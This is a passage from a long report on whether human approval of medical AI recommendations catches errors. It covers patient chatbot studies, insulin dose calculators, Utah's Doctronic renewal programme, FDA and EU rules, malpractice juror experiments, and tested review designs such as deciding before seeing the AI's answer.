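| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

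People without an LLM chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, and more often named a relevant condition (odds ratio 1.76, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

Part of the problem was what people told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models contributed too. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

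People also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 38.7% of conditions correct, so picking from the suggestions at random would have worked almost as well. Some people noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them. One seems to have deliberately left out a symptom to test the model's answer.

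The participants were acting out someone else's illness, so they couldn't draw on years of living with their own bodies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people judge medical suggestions poorly than that they would miss an error about their own allergies. Real patients probably also fail to pass on symptoms, as the participants did, because they have to work out which ones matter without a written scenario.

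The difficulty remains with newer models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that they chose the right level of care 63.6% or 70.1% of the time on average, depending on the test format. *CARE-Bench* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases manageable at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice was much more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) when the patient's family or friends had played down the symptoms, and that most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

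These tests used written cases and no human users. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people who use those models will do any better.

### Confirming an insulin dose

Some systems leave the final approval to the patient. People with type 1 diabetes usually need a dose of insulin, called a *bolus*, with each meal. Many use a calculator that recommends the dose and requires them to confirm it, and no clinician reviews each dose.

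The patient enters the grams of carbohydrate in her meal and her blood glucose, unless a sensor supplies the glucose reading. The calculator combines these with settings that she or her clinic has already entered. *AIDCare*, which describes one such system, gives a formula that amounts to:

dose = *C*/*R* + (*G* − *T*)/*S* − *I*

Here *C* is the carbohydrate in grams, *R* is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, *G* is her current glucose, *T* is her target glucose, *S* is how far one unit lowers her glucose, and *I* is the insulin still active from earlier doses. The calculator never recommends less than zero or more than a preset maximum.

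Suppose a patient with a glucose of 175 mg/dL and one unit of insulin still active is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Her insulin settings come from *User Performance Evaluation of Four Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems*: one unit per 15 g of carbohydrate, a target of 100 mg/dL, and a drop of 25 mg/dL per unit.

60/15 + (175 − 100)/25 − 1 = 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 units

She sees the recommendation of 6 units and confirms it. Any of three errors would have raised it to 8:

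- She misjudges the portion and enters 90 g.
- Her meter wrongly reads 225.
- The carbohydrate setting is one unit per 10 g when it should be 15.

The two extra units would take her glucose down to a dangerously low 50 mg/dL or so, instead of 100. She would probably miss all three errors when asked to confirm, because she already believes the numbers on the screen. Her best chance of catching them is to remember that she normally takes 6 units for this meal.

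A patient's confirmation is better suited to catching errors where the screen shows something the patient didn't intend. In 2023, Insulet, maker of the Omnipod 5 insulin pump, found that its Android app ignored a decimal point if the user typed it first. An FDA recall notice gives the example of someone typing ".2" to request 0.2 units. Fierce Biotech (2024) reported that the fault could result in ten times the intended dose, such as 3 units instead of 0.3.

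Users had two chances to notice the wrong dose, which appeared on both the calculator screen and the confirmation screen. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) mentions two reports of adverse events, but nobody knows how many other users saw the error and corrected it. A maximum dose wouldn't have helped much, since 3 units is an ordinary amount for many people. A later FDA recall covered an iPhone version that could read 0.1 units as 1 unit when the phone used a comma as the decimal separator.

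Designers can divide the work according to what each person knows. In *AIDCare*, clinicians lock the settings, and an AI estimates the carbohydrate from a photo of the meal for the patient to confirm. She can say that the drink in the photo wasn't sugar-free, but she may be no better than the AI at estimating grams of rice. *A Hybrid CNN–MLLM Architecture for Image-Based Nutrition Estimation* shows mathematically that any error in the portion estimate carries directly into the dose. By contrast, *Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* describes an app that calculates the settings from the prescribed doses patients type in. One mistyped number could distort every recommendation until somebody notices.

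### What Doctronic's users acknowledge

In Utah, an AI made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 long-term medicines. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The terms are in an agreement the parties signed in October 2025, titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

Under section 6.G, Doctronic must tell users four things before the AI discusses their renewal:

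- the company's name and contact details
- that they are dealing with generative AI
- how the company will use and share their data
- how to complain to the state's AI office

Users have to acknowledge four points before they can continue. None of them covers the medical risks of renewing a drug without seeing a doctor, how often the AI makes mistakes, or whether a doctor will review its decision.

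Schedule B, which contains Doctronic's proposal and safety protocol, goes a little further. Patients must receive notice of the programme and consent to take part, and they can ask for a doctor's review at any point. But the schedule doesn't specify what the notice must include about medical risk. At first, doctors review renewals before the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and later in the programme they review them afterwards. The schedule doesn't require Doctronic to tell patients which arrangement applies to them. Other disclosure laws still apply, and Doctronic may choose to tell patients more than the schedule requires.

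The AI's medical questions probably catch more errors than the acknowledgements do. Schedule B requires it to ask about several things, including side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It also checks a photo of the medicine's label against pharmacy records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that pharmacy records can still list a drug that a doctor has stopped, and that they don't contain blood test results. A patient may be able to correct the outdated listing, but she is unlikely to know her latest kidney results.

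In May 2026 the office proposed extra checks for three drugs that prevent clots, including apixaban. Before each refill, the AI would ask about unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and any planned procedures. A "yes" to any of these would send the case to a doctor. The proposal also calls for regular doctor's visits and up-to-date laboratory results, which would cover problems the patient can't feel.

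### When each approval relies on the other

A woman asks her clinic for three more months of a blood pressure tablet, assuming that her doctor will look at her blood tests before agreeing. The doctor has forty requests waiting and assumes that a patient with a problem would have mentioned it. Neither finds out that the woman's kidneys have been getting worse since the spring.

Something like this could happen without AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes ordinary clinics where a covering clinician approves refills from a queue with little individual review, though it says precise national data are limited. An AI that prepares each request neatly could encourage both assumptions.

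Adding a second approval can let more bad recommendations through. Suppose a doctor working alone would catch 60% of them. If a patient independently catches 30% of the rest, together they stop 72%. But the doctor may check less carefully because the patient can object, and the patient may check less carefully because a doctor has already checked. If the doctor then catches only 45%, and the patient only 10% of the rest, together they stop about 50%, which is fewer than the doctor would have stopped alone.

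These numbers are invented, and the argument is reasoned rather than drawn from research. The closest studies test only parts of it. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 US adults had a short therapy session with a chatbot playing a human doctor. The "doctor" then asked an AI for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed. When it disagreed, they were more likely to see the doctor as lazy and the medicine as uncertain.

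A patient can reasonably be reassured when her doctor and the AI agree, if they reached their opinions independently. If the doctor only approved what the AI wrote, their agreement is almost no evidence that the recommendation is right, but she may find it just as comforting.

In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the doctor label didn't significantly raise their trust in the low-accuracy ones.

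There is less evidence about the doctor's side. In Parikh's palliative care trial, clinicians let most referrals go ahead. Some may have let doubtful referrals through because the patient could refuse, but they may equally have thought the referrals were sensible. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same mix of good and bad recommendations, telling half the doctors that the patient will check the plan next, and counting the errors each group approves.

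## Laws that require a human decision, and who is liable for it

Many laws rest on the assumption that a clinician will check what software recommends. In the United States, this assumption helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software.

### The four tests in US device law

Software that helps to diagnose or treat a disease is normally a medical device, and its maker may need the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support from these rules. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program has to pass four tests to qualify:

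1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from sensors such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

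Two programs could use the same model to recommend the same drug, but under the fourth test only the one that didn't show the basis for its recommendation would be a device. The FDA gives the example of software that ranks depression treatments for a particular patient. The doctor has time to think and can see which of the patient's data the software used. The software is still a device, because it doesn't supply the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify which studies best match the patient.

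For software to pass, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language who it is for, what data it needs, how they built and validated it, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected data.

The lisinopril software could probably meet these recommendations. The FDA treats ordinary blood pressure readings from separate visits as medical information, not as a sensor pattern, and the decision isn't urgent. But the doctor could review everything on the screen and still add lisinopril to amlodipine, which his patient isn't taking. A missing-data warning wouldn't help, because the amlodipine entry in the record is out of date, not missing.

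A developer doesn't have to show that doctors actually review the basis for a recommendation, or that they catch errors when they try, though the FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. The doctors in the simulated intensive care ward had four explanations on the screen and looked at them hardly more often when the advice was unsafe.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

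The FDA says automation bias gets worse when people have to act quickly, so it treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the fourth test, however well its recommendations are explained. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours won't be.

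It makes sense to regulate urgent tools more strictly, but automation bias also affects unhurried decisions. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, it develops when people have several things to do and the machine is usually right, which describes a doctor approving routine prescriptions. Flawed advice seems to have misled the doctors in Qazi's trial even though they had more than 12 minutes per case. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics article from 2004. Better evidence is now available, and it gives more reason to worry about the unhurried decisions that the FDA exempts.

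The FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026, to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on January 29 to remove a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

The main change concerns software that offers only one recommendation. In 2022 the FDA expected exempt software to give the doctor a list of options. It still holds that a specific treatment directive fails the third test, but it now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise passes. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

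Covington, another law firm, notes that the FDA doesn't define when a single option is "clinically appropriate". This matters for the lisinopril software because several other drugs might also suit the woman. Its developer could avoid the problem by listing three drugs, but a list won't necessarily make the doctor think harder. In Spitzer's study, radiologists who saw a ranked list of diagnoses often adopted the first one when it was wrong.

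The other changes are smaller. The FDA moved its discussion of urgency and automation bias from the third test to the fourth, put more emphasis on not overloading clinicians with information, and accepted that some risk scores can be exempt from enforcement. Covington thinks the FDA still treats urgent decisions the same way in practice.

The guidance changes almost nothing for patients' tools. They can't use the exemption, because it requires a professional, so they remain devices under the FDA's existing policies. Under those policies, the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for some low-risk tools. Covington notes that the guidance has no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers and doesn't explain how generative AI could pass the four tests.

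### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions is generally regulated as a medical device, even if a doctor reviews its output. AI in a medical device counts as *high-risk* under the AI Act if an outside body must assess the device.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

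Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions can't prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty would be hard to enforce and that the Act focuses on developers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A developer that warns doctors about over-reliance still can't stop a hospital from giving each of them 200 cases a day. Hospitals have a separate duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

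When an AI system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. It does not require this two-person check for a chemotherapy dose recommended by AI.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists December 2, 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

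In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt these devices from most of the AI Act, but governments and the Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The question is still open because the EU is also reforming its device laws. TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection bodies, has criticised the position of the Parliament's health committee on that reform, warning that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

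### Decisions "based solely" on automation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits significant decisions based solely on automated processing, as described earlier. The exceptions are narrower for health data. A fully automated decision that uses such data requires safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Much therefore depends on the word "solely". European regulators say that a sign-off is more than a token only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. A doctor who approves every recommendation by reflex has the authority but isn't considering the data.

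In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides whether to make the loan. A patient could argue that a doctor who nearly always follows an AI's treatment score is in the lender's position. It is unclear whether the argument would succeed, because a doctor also has a professional duty to examine the case, and a high agreement rate may just mean that the AI is good.

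### Illinois and California

Some American states require a human decision for particular uses of AI. Under a law Illinois passed in August 2025, a therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist would. AI may produce a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify what the professional must read or do before approving a plan.

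Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change a patient's care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues can decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

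This is the closest any of these laws comes to defining adequate review. It lists what the reviewer has to consider, and nobody could consider all of it in the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on the average claim. The law also covers algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by saying that its program isn't AI. But it doesn't set a minimum time per case, limit a reviewer's caseload, or require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors. A regulator would have to infer from records whether a doctor had considered a patient's history or only opened it.

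California and Illinois protect patients from different mistakes. An insurer in California can let software approve care without a human, since the law restricts only decisions against the patient. Illinois requires a human to approve every AI-written treatment plan, because a bad plan can harm a client even if everyone accepts it.

### The standard of care

A patient harmed by an AI's recommendation can sue the doctor who approved it. Under both American and German law, the patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused their injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

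A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the *standard of care*. American courts traditionally defined this standard as the skill and knowledge that doctors customarily have. Some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, each side hires expert witnesses, and a jury decides which to believe. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

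An AI's advice can be right or wrong, and a doctor can follow or reject it.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor followed the advice** | The patient usually does well, and nobody sues. | The patient may suffer harm. The doctor can say that the AI agreed with her. |
| **The doctor rejected the advice** | The patient may suffer harm. The record shows that the doctor had a correct recommendation and ignored it. | The patient usually does well, and nobody sues. |

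Malpractice cases come from doctors who followed wrong AI advice or rejected correct advice. When a doctor rejects wrong advice, the patient has no injury to sue over, so the doctor gets no credit in court for catching the mistake. A cautious doctor who is unsure about the AI's advice will be influenced by which of the two errors juries punish more heavily.

In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that a doctor is generally safe from liability if she gives standard care, but at risk if she gives an unusual treatment that harms the patient, even if an AI recommended it. If so, doctors have reason to ignore an AI whenever it suggests an unusual treatment.

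### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this prediction on 2,000 US adults. Each read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the woman. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

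Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. The table gives the average ratings. A higher rating means a more reasonable decision, and so a lower risk of liability.

| What the AI advised and the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
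| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The German doctors' 6.07 appears in the paper as "60.07", an obvious misprint.)

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, which meant ignoring both the AI and normal practice. Surprisingly, rejecting nonstandard advice and giving the usual dose did not clearly improve a doctor's rating. In 2020, US adults rated a doctor who did this slightly below one who followed the AI and gave five times the standard dose. In the later experiments, the ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice were statistically equivalent.

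The influence of the AI may be weakening, however. In 2020, US adults rated a doctor about 1.2 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose she gave than if it had recommended the other one, whichever dose she gave. In 2023, the legal advantage of agreeing with the AI was about a third as large, at about 0.4 points, though Tacconelli and colleagues rightly stress that the overall pattern held. The two studies recruited people through different companies, so the drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes.

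The ratings also don't show how a court would rule. Most are above the midpoint of the scale, but nobody knows what rating corresponds to losing a case. Participants read a short summary and heard no expert witnesses, who in a real trial would argue about whether the AI's advice was worth following. The German doctors in the later experiments came from university hospitals and may not resemble court-appointed experts.

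### When the AI saw what the doctor missed

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 23, 2026) reports on research into whether mock jurors would find against such doctors. The main study, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Michael Bernstein and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, June 2025), concerns diagnosis, but the radiologist's position resembles that of a doctor who rejects a treatment recommendation.

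More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others learned that an AI had also missed the problem, or that it had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

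- With no AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient.
- When the AI missed the bleed too, 50% did.
- When the AI found the bleed, nearly 73% did.

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. The share of participants who sided with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by only about six when the AI was also wrong. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

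Part of the reason may be that people think AI is nearly always right. Some participants were told that the AI had missed the bleed and how often its "normal" results were wrong, and only a third of them sided with the patient. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. A competent defence lawyer would tell the jury about the AI's false alarms, so the penalty for disagreeing could be smaller in a real trial.

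In a later experiment with 282 people, the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had found. Penn State's press release *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in his duty if he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if he read it both before and after.

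The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when there was no AI, so a second reading may remove most of the penalty. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions of the story, so participants were presumably rewarding visible effort. That preference could still lead hospitals to adopt better habits, because doctors may catch more errors if they form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. But a second reading takes time, and it won't necessarily find the bleed even if it impresses a jury.

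### How liability could push doctors towards approval

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a probability *p* that an AI's recommendation is wrong, and suppose that following wrong advice would harm the patient as much as rejecting right advice. For the patient's sake, she should reject the recommendation whenever *p* is above 50%.

A doctor who thought only about her chances in court would make a different calculation. Let *F* be the chance of losing a case after following wrong advice and *R* the chance of losing one after rejecting right advice. She would reject the recommendation only when

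*p* > *R*/(*F* + *R*)

With the brain-bleed figures, *F* is 50% and *R* is 73%, so she would need to be 59% sure the AI was wrong. This is a fairly small push, since it would change her decision only when she thought the AI was slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The push to agree with the AI is much stronger when following bad advice carries little legal risk. If an AI wrongly flags a scan and the radiologist agrees, the patient gets another scan, some anxiety and a bill, but probably won't sue. If *F* is 5%, the radiologist would need to be about 94% sure that the AI was wrong before dismissing the flag. Bernstein worries about this kind of "defensive medicine". His co-author Grayson Baird told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

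Whether the risk of liability pushes a doctor to accept or reject an AI's advice on treatment depends on the recommendation. If the AI suggests a blood test, the doctor has strong legal reasons to agree. If it suggests stopping the blood thinner apixaban, following wrong advice could lead to a stroke and rejecting right advice could lead to a fatal bleed, so neither choice clearly protects the doctor from liability.

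Nobody has shown that doctors approve more recommendations because of these risks. The experiments measured jurors' opinions, and a doctor may not know what jurors think or may care much more about the patient than about being sued. Clinicians at Penda rejected a lot of good advice, though a Kenyan clinical officer's legal worries may be very different from an American radiologist's. The effect could also come through hospital policy. If a hospital's insurer dislikes undocumented disagreement, the hospital might require a written reason for every override but none for an approval, which would make approval easier as well as legally safer.

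### Blame without control

If reviewers can't reliably catch an AI's errors, a law that requires their approval may do little more than determine who is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public discussion was much more about their mistakes than about the system that had left them unprepared.

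*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. It also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm, and then to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. Although none of the laws above requires it, a hospital could produce similar evidence by planting errors in its doctors' normal workload and publishing how many they caught.

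In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often add a human to an automated system without deciding what the human is for. The person might be there to correct errors, treat the patient with dignity, slow the process down, answer for the result, or absorb liability. These roles need different people and conditions. A doctor needs time, information and the power to reject a recommendation in order to correct errors, but only a licence and insurance to absorb liability. If a statute simply says "review and approve", a hospital can appoint a doctor who is only equipped to absorb liability and still claim that the doctor is there to correct errors.

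Bettelheim quotes researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this happens because people see the human operator as in control, so responsibility "unduly shifts" to that person.

The best defence of these laws is that someone has to be answerable. A harmed patient can find the doctor's name on the order, demand an explanation, complain to a licensing board and sue. Without a responsible doctor, the patient might have to prove that a company's software was defective, when the company holds the training data and can afford better lawyers. An answerable doctor also has a reason to complain about a bad tool, and hospitals may listen to doctors more than to patients. Crootof and her colleagues accept that accountability can be a legitimate reason to involve a human.

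A doctor can be answerable for a decision without bearing the whole cost, though. American patients can also sue hospitals and developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, so a patient can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026.

How fair it is to blame a doctor for an error depends on whether the doctor could have prevented it. The doctor in the lisinopril case could have done so by asking one question, so it seems reasonable to hold him responsible, at least if his clinic gave him time to ask it. The intensive care doctor who approved 0.25 micrograms of noradrenaline instead of 0.1 had no practical way to find out which dose was right. She also signed the order, but the hospital that bought the software and the company that tested it had far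 more control over whether the dose was safe.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A complete shield would protect even the doctor who never asked about the amlodipine. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The two proposals belong together because if legislators passed only the shield, an injured patient could lose his claim against the doctor without gaining a realistic one against anyone else.

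## Changes to the review step that have been tested

Laws can require a doctor's approval, but hospitals and software designers decide how the doctor reviews the AI's recommendation. Researchers have tested several changes to that process, mostly by having participants diagnose written cases, so the results are only indirect evidence about how doctors would review treatment recommendations.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

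*Cognitive forcing* means making people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Software might hide its recommendation until the doctor has entered her own plan. The idea is older than medical language models, and early results are mixed. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, a 2019 study without AI, participants reasoned better with such a tool in interviews. A randomized trial didn't confirm the benefit, though participants may not have engaged with the tool enough for a fair test.

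*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment with AI. The 199 participants, recruited online, saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some versions, participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing versions, they first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice.

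When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, people followed it 48% of the time and picked the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

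Across all the meals, cognitive forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% correct, compared with 56%). Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, which is the trade-off in the sign-off formula.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always reduce people's reliance on wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the reviewers most in need of help.

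### A trial of which opinion should come first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order in which doctors and AI gave their opinions, using 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise those answers. The system could also compare the two opinions and criticise each diagnosis.

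| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who decided first, then saw the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

Doctors who saw the AI's answer first and doctors who decided first both did better than doctors without the AI. The two groups' scores differed by 3.0 points, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. The trial also found no sign that a doctor and the AI together did better than the AI alone.

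The result appears unfavorable to deciding first, but the trial didn't test whether deciding first helps doctors catch the AI's errors. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI was usually right, so doctors who stuck closely to its answers would tend to score well. Doctors who decide first might still be better at rejecting a dangerous recommendation. In the simulated intensive care ward, doctors chose their own doses first and stopped most of the AI's unsafe ones, but no comparison group saw the AI's doses first.

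When doctors decided before seeing the AI's answer, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) after they saw it, and fell in 12 (8%).

Deciding first also added about a minute and a half per case among doctors who followed the instructions, which would be 46 minutes a day for a doctor with 30 recommendations. The increase in practice would probably be larger, because the doctors in the faster group still worked through each case themselves instead of just signing.

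Patients may think it worth the time for a doctor to reach an independent view before using AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people who read imaginary consultations distrusted doctors who used AI for diagnosis, unless the doctor had formed their own view first.

### When the AI copies the doctor

A second opinion is less useful if the AI has already seen the first one. Everett and colleagues compared 58 cases and found that, when the doctor answered first, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, even though the AI had instructions to ignore them. When the AI went first, the lists overlapped completely in only 3% of cases.

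In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight language models in 21 configurations. When the models also saw reasoning from a doctor who had missed the correct diagnosis, they included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and about zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

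The models also repeated dangerous suggestions about what to do next. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those that experts thought could lead to death. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, which is still far from safe.

AI Consult in Kenya sometimes endorsed a clinical officer's own mistakes. With tools like this, the officer may take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating her own judgment.

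The software could write and store its own recommendation before it sees the doctor's plan, then reveal it once she has committed to hers. Another option is to tell the model that the doctor is unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested such wording on three models, and it recovered the accuracy lost to the doctor's bad reasoning.

### Traffic lights for doubtful advice

A warning signal could take less time than having doctors decide before they see the AI's recommendation, because it shows them which recommendations most need checking. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors who had training in AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

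In one trial, two groups of doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a score and a coloured light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models. The doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

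Under the rules planned in the trial's registration, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light turns red if the three models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's known accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy were 90%, an average of 85% would produce a red light and 95% an orange one.

The gain is encouraging, but it comes from the accuracy figure and the light together, so either might account for most of it. Telling doctors how often the AI is right could matter a lot on its own. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), doctors went through a step meant to adjust their trust in an AI but received no warning if they trusted it too much. They overestimated its accuracy by about 30%, and their diagnoses were no better than those of other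 doctors. But an accuracy figure from a standard test may be too high for a particular clinic's patients.

### When the light is wrong

Language models are probably better at spotting errors that researchers plant than the kinds of errors models make themselves. Three capable models may all detect the error when a researcher changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, but a case that misleads ChatGPT may mislead the other models too. One of the three raters was also GPT-5.1, the model that supplied the recommendations, so it was partly rating its own output.

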